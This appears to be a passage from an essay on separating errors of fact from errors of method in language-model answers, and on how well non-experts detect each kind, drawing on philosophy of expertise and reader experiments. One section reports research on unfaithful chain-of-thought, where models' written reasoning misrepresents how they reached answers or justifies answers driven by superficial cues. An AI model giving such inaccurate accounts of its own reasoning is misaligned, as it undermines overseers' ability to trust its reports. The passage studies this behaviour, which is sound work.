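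This test can also reject good arguments. Comparing the operations within each stone size was right, but the rule behind it, "a treatment that does better in every subgroup is more effective", fails when patients are grouped by whether their blood pressure is high or low after treatment. The rule needs the condition that the subgroups existed before treatment, and finding that condition takes some knowledge of statistics.

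Plumer gives an example of an argument that is hard to generalise. The argument is that some farmers in a region make a profit without cheap government water, so any farmer there could make a profit if the government stopped supplying it. Pointing to another region where farmers would go bankrupt without the water doesn't refute this, because the argument depends on local prices and on how similar the region's farms are.

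How much a reader should repair an argument depends on the reader's purpose. *A Dialogic Exercise*, another chapter by Govier, is a debate between two characters on this point. Charmides wants to know whether the conclusion is true, so he adds any plausible premise that helps. Lysis wants to know whether the arguer gave good reasons, so he adds only premises that the arguer accepted or was committed to. Someone who grades a model's reasoning has Lysis's purpose. A grader who adds premises as Charmides does will credit the model with reasoning it never wrote.

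### Arithmetic slips and mathematical truths

Suppose an answer contains the line "81 + 192 = 263, so open surgery succeeded in 263 patients". The equation is false, so it is an error of fact. It is also a mistake in addition, which sounds like an error of method.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish copying errors from calculation errors. A copying error changes a number that appeared correctly earlier in the text, so a reader can detect it by looking back. A calculation error gives the wrong value when a number first appears, so a reader has to redo the calculation to detect it. Neither check requires judging the argument, so it seems best to count both as errors of fact.

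Carrying out the wrong calculation correctly is an error of method. For example, if a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h, a model might calculate its average speed as (60 + 40)/2 = 50 km/h. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would not reveal the error. The average speed is 48 km/h, because the car spends longer on the slower leg.

Mathematics also causes trouble for the definition of validity. A mathematical truth can't be false under any circumstances, so no argument for it can have true premises and a false conclusion. Every such argument is therefore valid by that definition, including "Paris is in France, so there are infinitely many prime numbers" and the digit-cancelling argument for 16/64 = 1/4. Plumer quotes the logicians Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, who raised this problem in 1961. Hitchcock's move to a general rule helps show what is wrong with the cancelling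 argument. The rule "Cancelling a digit that appears above and below the line leaves a fraction's value unchanged" is false, as 12/24 shows, even though the result for 16/64 is true.

### False statements about a method

The blood-pressure answer used a t-test on readings that weren't independent. Now suppose that it also includes this sentence:

> The t-test does not need independent observations, so we can use all 400 readings.

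An introductory statistics textbook is enough to refute this, so it is an error of fact. But the sentence is also the answer's justification for using the test. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) explains how one sentence can have either role. "All the children in this class have been vaccinated" can be information that supports a claim, or it can be a *warrant*, a rule that permits the step from information to a claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced the term in 1958.

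The expanded answer contains both kinds of error. Deleting the false sentence removes the error of fact but leaves the unsuitable test, which is now harder to detect because the reader has no false claim to check. Errors of method are therefore easier to detect when a model states its assumptions, even if those assumptions are false.

### Written reasoning that did not produce the answer

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call this text *unfaithful* if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

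Yee and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, using four collections of mathematical word problems. They took solutions with valid reasoning and a correct answer, changed one important number in each, cut off the text after the change, and had the model continue. Continuing from the wrong number would lead to a wrong final answer, but sometimes the model reached the right one. Yee and colleagues called the recovery faithful if the model pointed out the mistake first, and unfaithful if it mentioned no mistake, because then the answer didn't follow from the written steps.

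All three models recovered more often when the planted number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones, while unfaithful recoveries increased sharply in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery probably have different mechanisms. They also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models justified answers that actually came from superficial cues in the question.

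The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The planted errors were artificial. The experiment measures whether the text is consistent with the answer, which is only indirect evidence about what happens inside the model.

An unfaithful recovery contains an error of method because it reaches a correct conclusion by unsound reasoning. The opposite case, in which a model guesses an answer and then writes a valid proof of it, is harder to classify. The proof contains no error of method, because a reader can use it to confirm the answer however the model found it. But the reader shouldn't assume that the model will solve the next problem by the method in the proof.

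How a result was produced matters more in data analysis. Suppose a model tries 20 subgroups, presents the best result as if it were the only one, and writes "I chose this subgroup before looking at the data." The sentence is an error of fact, and presenting the result that way is an error of method. A log of the commands the model ran would reveal both.

### Sorting errors by the check that exposes them

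One proposal is to classify these cases by the check that exposes the error. If a lookup is enough, it is an error of fact. If someone has to judge how the parts of the answer relate to each other, it is an error of method.

One proposal is to classify an error as one of fact if a source can refute it, and as one of method if only a judgement can. The associated conditional is then an error of method, since no source lists it and refuting it takes a judgement about the comparison. A false statement about the t-test is an error of fact, while silently misusing the test is an error of method. Arithmetic slips count as errors of fact if we treat a calculator as a source. The proposal is also practical, because it sorts errors by the help a reader needs.

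Classifying errors by whether a lookup can expose them works less well when the available sources change. In 1986, nobody could look up what was wrong with the kidney-stone totals. After Julious and Mullee's article in 1994, anyone could, so the pooled answer's error would have changed from one of method to one of fact even though the answer stayed the same. We can avoid this by separating the conclusion from the argument for it. A lookup can now show that the conclusion is disputed, but the inference from the totals was already unsound in 1986. A lookup also can't expose an unsound argument for a correct conclusion, because the source will agree with the conclusion.

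Some checks don't clearly belong with either errors of method or errors of fact. A computer can verify the steps of a proof written in a formal language without a human judging them, but the errors it detects are invalid steps, which are errors of method. If an answer says in one paragraph that a trial had 200 patients and in another that it had 300, at least one figure is false, but the reader notices this by comparing two parts of the answer. Misdescribing a source is an error of fact, but it can take an expert to confirm.

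The proposal also does not specify how strict the judgement should be. Competent analysts can disagree about whether a method suits the data, so one expert will accept some answers that another rejects. It is therefore better to keep the structural definition and use the type of check to decide borderline cases such as arithmetic.

### Published taxonomies

Researchers have proposed many classifications of language model errors, but few separate errors of fact from errors of method. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. The pooled answer and the answer with the invented trial would both fit this definition. The survey sorts failures by type of reasoning, such as intuitive, formal or physical, and by whether the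 failure is fundamental, is specific to one application, or consists of inconsistent performance when a task changes slightly.

"Hallucination" often covers both kinds of error too. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a survey by Zhang and colleagues uses the term for departures from the user's input, from earlier context and from established knowledge. Only the last kind is clearly an error of fact. An answer to a question the user didn't ask departs from the user's input, so it could count as a hallucination even if every sentence in it is true.

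Martin-Boyle and colleagues' own schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories, and mostly keeps "hallucination" for invented or false content. Liu and colleagues' categories are narrower, because they cover only the reasoning behind short answers. Some of the categories from both correspond to errors of fact or method as follows:

| Source | Category | Error of fact or method? |
|---|---|---|
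| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Hallucinated citation information | Fact |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Correct concept, wrong details | Fact |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Self-contradiction | At least one false claim, found by comparing parts of the answer |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Missed main point | Method, if the conclusion depends on it |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Question redirection | Method |
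| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Verbosity | Neither |
| Liu and colleagues | Wrong context knowledge | Fact |
| Liu and colleagues | Missing evidence | Method (omission) |
| Liu and colleagues | Questionable cause | Method (invalid step) |
| Liu and colleagues | Begging the question | Method (circular reasoning) |

Neither scheme has a category for statistical tests used when their assumptions don't hold, or for analyses chosen after seeing the results. The omission is understandable, since one covers questions about existing papers and the other covers pronouns, but an evaluation built on either could miss errors that matter a great deal in data analysis.

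Nguyen and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Yee and colleagues, offer a classification closer to the distinction between fact and method. They divide mistakes in chains of thought into factual errors, coherence errors and answer errors. They also noticed that the reasoning and the final answer can differ in accuracy, and that this difference may grow with model size.

Specific categories can also make errors easier to find. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to detect reasoning that contradicted itself or didn't match its answer. When they gave it their detailed categories, its F1 score was 52.2%, which was 10 to 15 points higher than with two simpler methods but below the human score of 66.7%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The human score is notably low, given that Liu and colleagues had chosen questions that people find very easy to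 answer.

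## The argument that non-experts miss errors of method

Many people who put technical questions to a chatbot are non-experts in the methods its answers use. There is a plausible argument that these readers will miss errors of method more often than errors of fact:

1. A reader can test a factual claim on its own, with a lookup check.
2. To judge a method, a reader must know the conditions under which it works and the alternatives to it.
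3. An omission leaves nothing on the page to look up.
4. Readers without this knowledge fall back on signs of competence, such as fluency, coherence and confidence.
5. In text from a language model, those signs no longer separate good reasoning from bad.
6. Therefore, non-experts miss errors of method more often than errors of fact.

The argument's first three premises are about what readers are able to check, but its conclusion is about how often they miss errors. The argument therefore also needs the premise that readers check what they can.

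Reliance on fluency also can't explain why readers would miss one kind of error more often than the other, because a confident tone adds as much credibility to a false date as to a bad inference. Any difference has to come from how hard each kind is to check.

### Looking up a claim

A reader can look up the figure of 289 successful keyhole operations and ignore the rest of the answer, but some claims are harder to check. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. A novice can understand some esoteric statements, like the figure of 289, and lacks only the information to confirm them. Others use technical terms the novice has never learned. A search engine helps much more with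 the statements the novice can understand.

Some facts may also be out of a layman's reach. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on facts in astronomy and chemistry. They write that a layman has no observatory or laboratory and would probably damage the instruments if he got into one. If he did manage an observation that contradicted the accepted result, he could rightly assume he had made a mistake.

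This is usually not a serious problem, because a lookup check only requires the reader to see whether a reliable source agrees, not to repeat the observation. The reader still depends on others, but on the experts who wrote the source instead of the chatbot. Hardwig thinks this kind of dependence is rational, because a layman can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for a claim. The objection still holds for facts that appear in no accessible source, such as an unpublished measurement, and for misdescribed sources that only a specialist can follow.

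A bigger problem is that readers may not bother to check. If an error is one that readers can find only by checking, then:

- share of errors detected = share of errors checked × share of those checks that expose the error

Suppose readers look up 5% of the false claims they read, and a lookup exposes 90% of those, so they detect 4.5% of errors of fact. If the same readers notice 10% of errors of method just by following the argument, they miss errors of fact more often, even though a lookup is far more reliable than their judgement of methods.

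These numbers are made up, but it is realistic to assume that readers rarely check. Even journal referees let through most of the invented citations in Zhao and colleagues' sample of preprints, so it would be surprising if casual readers routinely looked things up. The first premise is therefore mostly true, but we can't infer from it how many errors of fact readers catch.

### Judging a method

To see what is wrong with the t-test on 400 blood-pressure readings, a reader has to know that the test assumes independent readings. It also helps to know an alternative, such as averaging each patient's readings before comparing the groups. Without one, the reader can't tell whether using the t-test was a serious mistake or the best anyone could do.

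Hardwig thinks he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters, but writes that he is "not competent to assess the merits of those studies" because he doesn't know the issues surrounding research methods in social science. He can't even read the books and articles that support his beliefs about relativity physics. A search engine would give him more studies to read but wouldn't make him better at assessing them.

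Goldman likewise thinks that novices struggle to judge how strongly an expert's evidence supports the conclusion, even when they understand the evidence. An error of method is a flaw in how the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman is more optimistic than Hardwig about indirect grounds for trust. A novice can ask whether other experts agree, what credentials each expert has, who has an interest in the outcome, and who has been right before. But neither philosopher expects novices to have much success assessing the argument directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later response to Goldman, calls that approach "extremely unpromising".

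These arguments are philosophical and include no measurements of what novices can do, and they are too pessimistic about some errors. A reader must know all of a method's conditions to establish that it is sound, but can sometimes reject it after seeing a single fault. Someone with no training can see that a contest is unfair if one program had five attempts at each problem and the other had one, or that something is wrong if an answer says a trial had 200 patients and bases its conclusion on 300. Hardwig concedes that a layman who asks the right questions might expose a few incompetents, though only the more obvious ones.

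The pooled answer about kidney stones is an intermediate case. A reader can ask whether the two groups of patients were alike without having heard of Simpson's paradox, but a reader who doesn't know that this question matters may never ask it. The second premise holds for errors that depend on a field's specialised knowledge, and the proportion of such errors will vary by subject.

Experts also miss errors of method. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly three in ten.

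The error reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation, which defeats the purpose of a randomised trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

The study also tested training. One group received a self-teaching package, another attended a workshop and a third got neither. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, report that after training the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, against 2.13 in the control group. This advantage faded, so a short course seems to help only a little.

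The reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. Times Higher Education published a letter from someone who had reviewed a paper in a similar *BMJ* test. He had listed three fatal flaws, said there were more, and offered the editors a fuller review. But in the 2008 study, the reviewers who didn't reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did. Already having enough reasons for rejection can't explain the first group's shorter lists.

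A defender of the argument could also reply that many medical reviewers are primarily clinicians, and so may be non-experts in trial methods by the definition used here. This may explain some of the misses, but it makes the argument harder to apply, because few readers would then count as experts. The study had no lay readers for comparison, so it didn't measure how much the reviewers' knowledge helped them. But people whom a leading journal trusts to judge methods missed most of the planted errors, or at least didn't report them.

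It also does not support the idea that errors of method are the ones that usually go undetected. The *BMJ* reviewers reported about 30% of them, while only about 15% of the invented citations in Zhao and colleagues' sample disappeared before publication. These figures are not directly comparable, because the errors in the first study were planted and those in the second were real. Still, experts can evidently overlook errors that are easy to check at least as often as errors that are hard to judge.

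### What the text leaves out

A reader can search for a false number because it appears in the text. The pooled answer omits stone size, so the reader has to think of it unprompted. That takes some idea of what a fair comparison of treatments should include, which an expert has learned and a non-expert usually hasn't.

Readers can get round this problem by checking the answer against the source it cites, if the source includes the missing condition. This check fails for the pooled answer because the abstract of the 1986 study also gives only the totals.

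A checklist can help in such cases by supplying questions the reader would otherwise have to think of, such as "Were the groups similar before treatment?" Checklists exist for common kinds of research, including randomised trials, so the third premise is too strong. An omission leaves nothing in the answer to look up, but a reader can sometimes look up what the answer should have contained.

Using a checklist well still takes some judgement. The reader must choose one that fits the method and decide whether a missing item affects the conclusion, since most omissions are harmless. Expert reviewers often miss omissions too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. This suggests that most readers find omissions hard to spot, and perhaps that experts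 have less of an advantage than the argument assumes.

### Signs of competence

A reader who can't assess an argument can still judge it by how it is presented, and Goldman thinks this is sometimes reasonable. If one expert in a debate answers every point and the other can't, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without special knowledge. Someone reading a single chatbot answer has even less to go on, because no opponent has tested it.

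Psychologists have found that ease of reading can affect judgements of truth. In an experiment that Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz published in 1999, people read statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours. They were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour stood out from the background. The statements were simple factual claims, so the experiment shows that fluency can also make errors of fact harder to notice.

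People also overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it much stronger for explanations than for facts such as the names of capital cities.

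The illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work, gives the argument some support beyond its premises. People who don't know the capital of Peru usually realise this and can look it up, but people who don't understand a statistical test may think they do and see no reason to check. However, Rozenblit and Keil studied how people judge their own knowledge, not whether the illusion also makes readers accept someone else's bad explanation.

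Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked a question closer to that one in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was circular because it only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves.

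Each explanation also had a version with irrelevant neuroscience. For the curse of knowledge, the addition was a claim that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe involved in self-knowledge. The bad explanation would still be circular even if this claim were true, so a reader who looked it up wouldn't learn whether the explanation works.

Weisberg and colleagues showed these explanations to 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts, who rated how satisfying each one was from −3 to +3. Every participant read both good and bad explanations. Each novice and expert saw either only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it, while the students saw both versions.

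All three groups preferred the good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience made the bad ones more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it. Taking a class in the subject apparently didn't protect the students from this effect, though 22 students is a very small sample.

The results support the fourth premise, but they also show that novices could to some extent tell good explanations from circular ones, which contain an error of method. Weisberg and colleagues measured satisfaction, and a reader can find an explanation satisfying without being convinced that it is true.

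Later experiments had mixed results. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* reports that several independent laboratories had replicated the original finding. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested whether explanations with neuroscience scored higher just because they were longer. They found that length and neuroscience independently raised ratings. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a related experiment in which people compared good and bad explanations directly. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

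Pictures of brains seem to matter much less than text. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications of an earlier study in which an image had made an article more credible. They tested nearly 2,000 people and, after adding the original data, found an average effect of only 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little evidence that brain images are unusually influential. They point out that a study people often cite on this subject, by Weisberg and colleagues, didn't test images.

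Irrelevant detail from other sciences may not have much effect either. Researchers had reported that people prefer explanations that refer to a more fundamental science, such as biological explanations that mention chemistry. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) did not replicate this finding in three preregistered experiments.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments in which the average effect on lay readers was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found the material or on mock jurors' verdicts. This matters for the argument about errors of method because a reader may find a wrong answer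 satisfying without accepting it.

Väth and colleagues also ran their own online experiment, collecting 1,624 ratings from 430 people, who ranged from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience and related fields. Neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, consistent with the original study. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a difference of only 0.69 on a scale from −3 to +3.

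Väth and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that experts were better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some experienced academics gave circular explanations two or three points. Only 84 of the participants had a doctorate or a more senior position in neuroscience or a related field, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Some evidence suggests that expertise helps. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) tested 580 people with graduate-level training in six sciences or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that its experts gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much larger difference. Scientists from other fields remained susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience, which supports defining a non-expert as someone without expertise in the relevant field,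 whatever their other education.

Väth and colleagues have also given one of the original 18 items to students in a course on scientific practice every year since 2008. By 2022, 887 students had each rated one version on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience barely changed the average rating of the bad explanation, from −0.04 to 0.07, but lowered that of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28. One item's result may not mean much, since the online ratings varied about as much between items as between good and bad explanations.

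Features other than irrelevant neuroscience can also make an explanation look better than it is. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people like explanations that are longer, include more causes, or give the phenomenon a label that explains nothing. A chatbot can easily produce explanations with all of these features. On the whole, the evidence supports a weaker version of the fourth premise, in which superficial signs influence non-experts' judgements without replacing them.

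### When good writing stops being a signal

Mathematicians could once tell something about a proof from how well its author wrote. In *Proof by intimidation*, a 2026 Live Science article, the UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner Terence Tao said, "If you were a terrible mathematician, you would also be a terrible mathematical writer". Such a writer would emphasise the wrong things, he said, but AI had "broken that signal". The article also describes a 2025 meeting where leading mathematicians tested OpenAI's o4-mini and were amazed by how much it sounded like a real mathematician. One of them, Ken Ono, acknowledged that its convincing answers could be incorrect.

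Bayes' rule makes the loss precise. Write the odds that a proof is sound as the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed. Then a reader who sees that the proof is well written should update like this:

- odds after seeing good writing = odds before × P(well written if sound) / P(well written if flawed)

Suppose half of the proofs in a pile are sound. If human authors write 80% of the sound proofs and 20% of the flawed ones well, a well-written proof has an 80% chance of being sound. If a model writes 95% of both kinds well, a well-written proof has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as any proof in the pile. The model's proofs needn't be worse than the human ones for this to happen. Even if 95% of them were sound, a reader couldn't use the quality of the writing to pick out the other 5%.

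The quality of writing was always an imperfect guide to whether an argument was sound. It helped readers dismiss incompetent authors, but it was much less useful for finding mistakes by competent ones. In 1993, Andrew Wiles, a very competent mathematician, presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and newspapers around the world reported his success. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which Wiles took another year to fix.

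Tao is reporting his experience, and he didn't measure how strongly good writing correlates with correctness in proofs by models. His remark also applies to experts, who may have used bad writing to decide which papers to skip. But experts can still check the proof itself, while non-experts have lost one of the few clues they had.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes a broader claim in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He writes that readers treat plausible language as a substitute for truth because they are primed to trust fluent text. The experiments he describes compared how people and models judge news sources and moral dilemmas. They are relevant to whether models reason as people do, but don't test how much readers trust fluent answers.

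Non-experts can also look for signs outside the prose. They could ask the same question twice and see whether the answers agree, like the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on short factual questions. But this may not reveal an error of method that a model makes every time. For example, two answers could agree because both compare the kidney-stone totals. Goldman similarly worries that agreement among experts who all follow one guru adds little evidence if they never think independently.

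### What a non-expert can detect with a given effort

The argument doesn't establish that non-experts usually miss errors of method more often. Readers may check so few facts that most errors of fact escape as well, and some errors of method are obvious to anyone. A narrower claim avoids these objections: **with a given amount of effort, a non-expert can detect a larger share of errors of fact than of errors of method.**

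A reader could expose Hartwell and Osei's trial with ten minutes of online searching. In the same time, the reader could confirm every figure in the pooled answer and still believe its conclusion. With another hour, the reader could look up many more claims, but this wouldn't help with the pooled answer unless the reader came across a discussion of these data or learned how to compare treatments fairly. By then the reader would be on the way to becoming an expert, a possibility Goldman deliberately sets aside.

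This claim is about typical errors, and it has exceptions in both directions. A reader can notice a plain contradiction in seconds, but may need years of training to confirm that a paper in algebraic geometry doesn't contain the theorem an answer cites. How much more often non-experts miss errors of method therefore depends on the subject and the mix of errors. The difference should also be larger when readers have time, sources and a reason to check, and could disappear when they only skim. An experiment that records only what people notice while skimming can't test the claim, because it doesn't measure what they could have found by checking.

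## Experiments on what readers notice

To test this claim directly, researchers would give experts and non-experts the same model-written answers, some with errors of fact and some with errors of method. Both groups would have equal time and access to sources, and the researchers would count the errors of each kind that each group found. No published study of model-written text seems to have done this.

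The experts matter because planted errors vary in difficulty. Suppose non-experts find 60% of the errors of fact and 30% of the errors of method. The gap could just mean that the researchers planted obvious false dates and subtle fallacies. If experts find 90% and 85%, the non-experts' extra trouble with errors of method probably comes from their lack of training. If experts find 65% and 35%, lack of training explains little of the gap.

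*Don't overthink it* compared experts and novices on several types of error in business process diagrams, which chart the steps of a company's work. High-performing experts were better than other participants at recognising diagrams without errors, but they found no more of the errors than weaker experts did. These diagrams follow formal drawing rules, so the result may not apply to prose.

### Errors planted in moral reasoning

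For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each worker saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The worker then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

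GPT-4V wrote the original explanations, which another model and two human annotators checked. Park and colleagues then planted errors of three types. Here is an invented example of a clean explanation:

> The car is parked in a space for disabled drivers. It has no permit on display. Drivers without a permit shouldn't use these spaces, so parking here is unacceptable.

- An *omission* deletes a step that the verdict depends on, such as the second sentence.
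- A *contradiction* reverses a step so that it conflicts with the others, as in "It has a permit on display."
- A *hallucination* adds something that isn't in the picture or description, such as a woman in a wheelchair waiting for the space.

Some readers reported errors in clean explanations too. The last column subtracts this false-alarm rate:

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | After subtracting false alarms |
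|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50.8 points |

If readers who miss the planted error still raise false alarms at the usual rate, subtracting that rate slightly understates detection. Dividing the figures in the last column by 0.845 corrects for this. The share of readers who noticed the error is then 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for hallucinations, which leaves the order unchanged.

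A hallucination here is an error of fact, which readers can easily check because the picture is on the same page. A contradiction also involves at least one false claim, but readers can find it by comparing the steps of the argument. They noticed contradictions about as often as invented details, which is evidence against the idea that non-experts overlook faulty reasoning in general. Missing steps were harder to notice, as the third premise of the argument in the previous section would predict.

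But some readers who accepted an omission may have been right to accept it. Park and colleagues deleted steps from explanations that had already passed a check for accuracy, so the missing step was normally true. In the parking example, anyone can see from the picture that the car has no permit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have found some missing steps too obvious to mention. The omission in the pooled answer about kidney stones is more dangerous because the missing premise is false. The experiment doesn't show how often readers would notice a missing premise that is false.

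### Agreement, tone and trust

Half of the explanations ended in a verdict that matched the label in the dataset, and half in the opposite verdict. This made a large difference to how often readers reported an error:

| Explanation | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

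Readers mostly agreed with the matching verdicts and disagreed with the others. Disagreement made them report more errors, including in clean explanations. After subtracting false alarms, detection rates for the three error types were similar, at 27, 51 and 47 percentage points when the verdict matched and 21, 55 and 51 when it didn't. Disagreement may therefore mainly make people readier to object, rather than more careful. Some of the "false alarms" may also be justified, since an explanation that reaches the wrong verdict could have a flaw outside the three planted types.

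Park and colleagues also tested the effect of tone by rewording the explanations to sound hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Readers' agreement and trust hardly changed. The averages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they apparently include explanations without errors, and part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions.

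Readers who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 from readers of explanations without errors. Readers who noticed an error gave an average of 1.99. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the reader missed the error and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations.

The experiment has several limits:

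- It covers only moral judgements about pictures, where most people have opinions of their own and no specialised method is involved.
- It had no expert group and didn't measure expertise.
- Readers answered a single yes-or-no question, so someone who said "yes" may have objected to something other than the planted error.
- The question told readers to consider whether there was an error, which an ordinary chatbot answer doesn't do.

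### Why omissions deserve special attention

Omissions were also hard for models to detect. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, which detected 30–68% of the omissions, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the hallucinations.

The wording of the question strongly affected how many omissions a model judge found. When asked only the general question about errors, the judge found 31% of omissions. With a description of the error types, it found 79%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. When the question focused on omissions, it found 90% but also flagged half of the clean explanations. A similar description of error types might help human readers, but the experiment didn't test this.

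Omissions also seem to be common in ordinary model output. When GPT-5.2 labelled errors in explanations from the six models that had no planted errors, omissions were the most frequent type. Park and colleagues say omissions accounted for 56–68% of the explanations. But in a smaller check, only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations contained any error, so the 56–68% may be a share of the errors rather than of the explanations.

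Medical evaluations show a similar pattern. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* classified 11,909 errors in models' answers. Missing points made up 39.7% of them, faulty causal inferences 17.1% and hallucinations 16.1%. On complex medical reasoning, 858 of the 891 errors were omissions.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoning patients written by language models and by physicians. Records by GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions and those by DeepSeek 1.62, against 0.68 for physicians. Fabrication rates didn't differ significantly. The evaluation doesn't show how many of the omissions undermined a conclusion, so they can't all count as errors of method. The results suggest that a reader who checks only for invented content will miss much of what is wrong.

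### Errors planted in a report

Among experiments on model-written text, the one closest to the missing experiment found almost no difference between the two kinds of error. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors. The students, all third-year e-commerce majors, had to mark each problem and explain it. An answer counted only if the explanation identified the planted error, which is a stricter test than Park and colleagues' yes-or-no question.

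| Planted error | Error of fact or method? | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misdescribed source | Fact | 52.9% |
| Logical fallacy | Method | 53.3% |
| Conclusion that doesn't fit the evidence | Method | 55.5% |

The near-equality is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears, because it is partly a product of the design. Fan and Chang first tried the errors out on a small group, aiming for a detection rate between 20% and 80% for each type. They rewrote items when a type's rate was above 90% or below 10%. This makes sense for comparing students, but it removes differences in difficulty that a comparison of error types would need to keep. There were also only four errors of each type, and Fan and Chang treat the results by type as exploratory.

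The errors of method were also relatively easy to spot. They included hasty generalisations, reversed causes, circular arguments and conclusions that contradicted the data. A student can recognise many of these without specialist training, unlike the misused t-test on blood-pressure readings. If the students couldn't search for the citations during the test, they had to judge them by appearance, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well lookup checks work.

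Fan and Chang designed the study mainly to test the effect of practice. For four rounds before the test, they assigned students to one of these arrangements:

- The AI wrote a draft, and the student evaluated and revised it.
- The student wrote a draft, the AI evaluated it, and the student revised it.
- The student wrote a draft, the AI revised it, and the student accepted or rejected each change.
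- The student worked without AI.

Students in the first group found 61.2% of the planted errors, compared with 51–53% in the other three. Out of four errors of each type, they found on average 2.49 citation errors, 2.36 fallacies and 2.50 mismatches between evidence and conclusion, compared with 1.92, 2.10 and 2.11 for the students who had worked without AI. So practice at judging whole AI-written texts seems to help with both kinds of error. Approving or rejecting individual changes didn't have the same benefit, perhaps because the AI had already selected the passages that needed attention.

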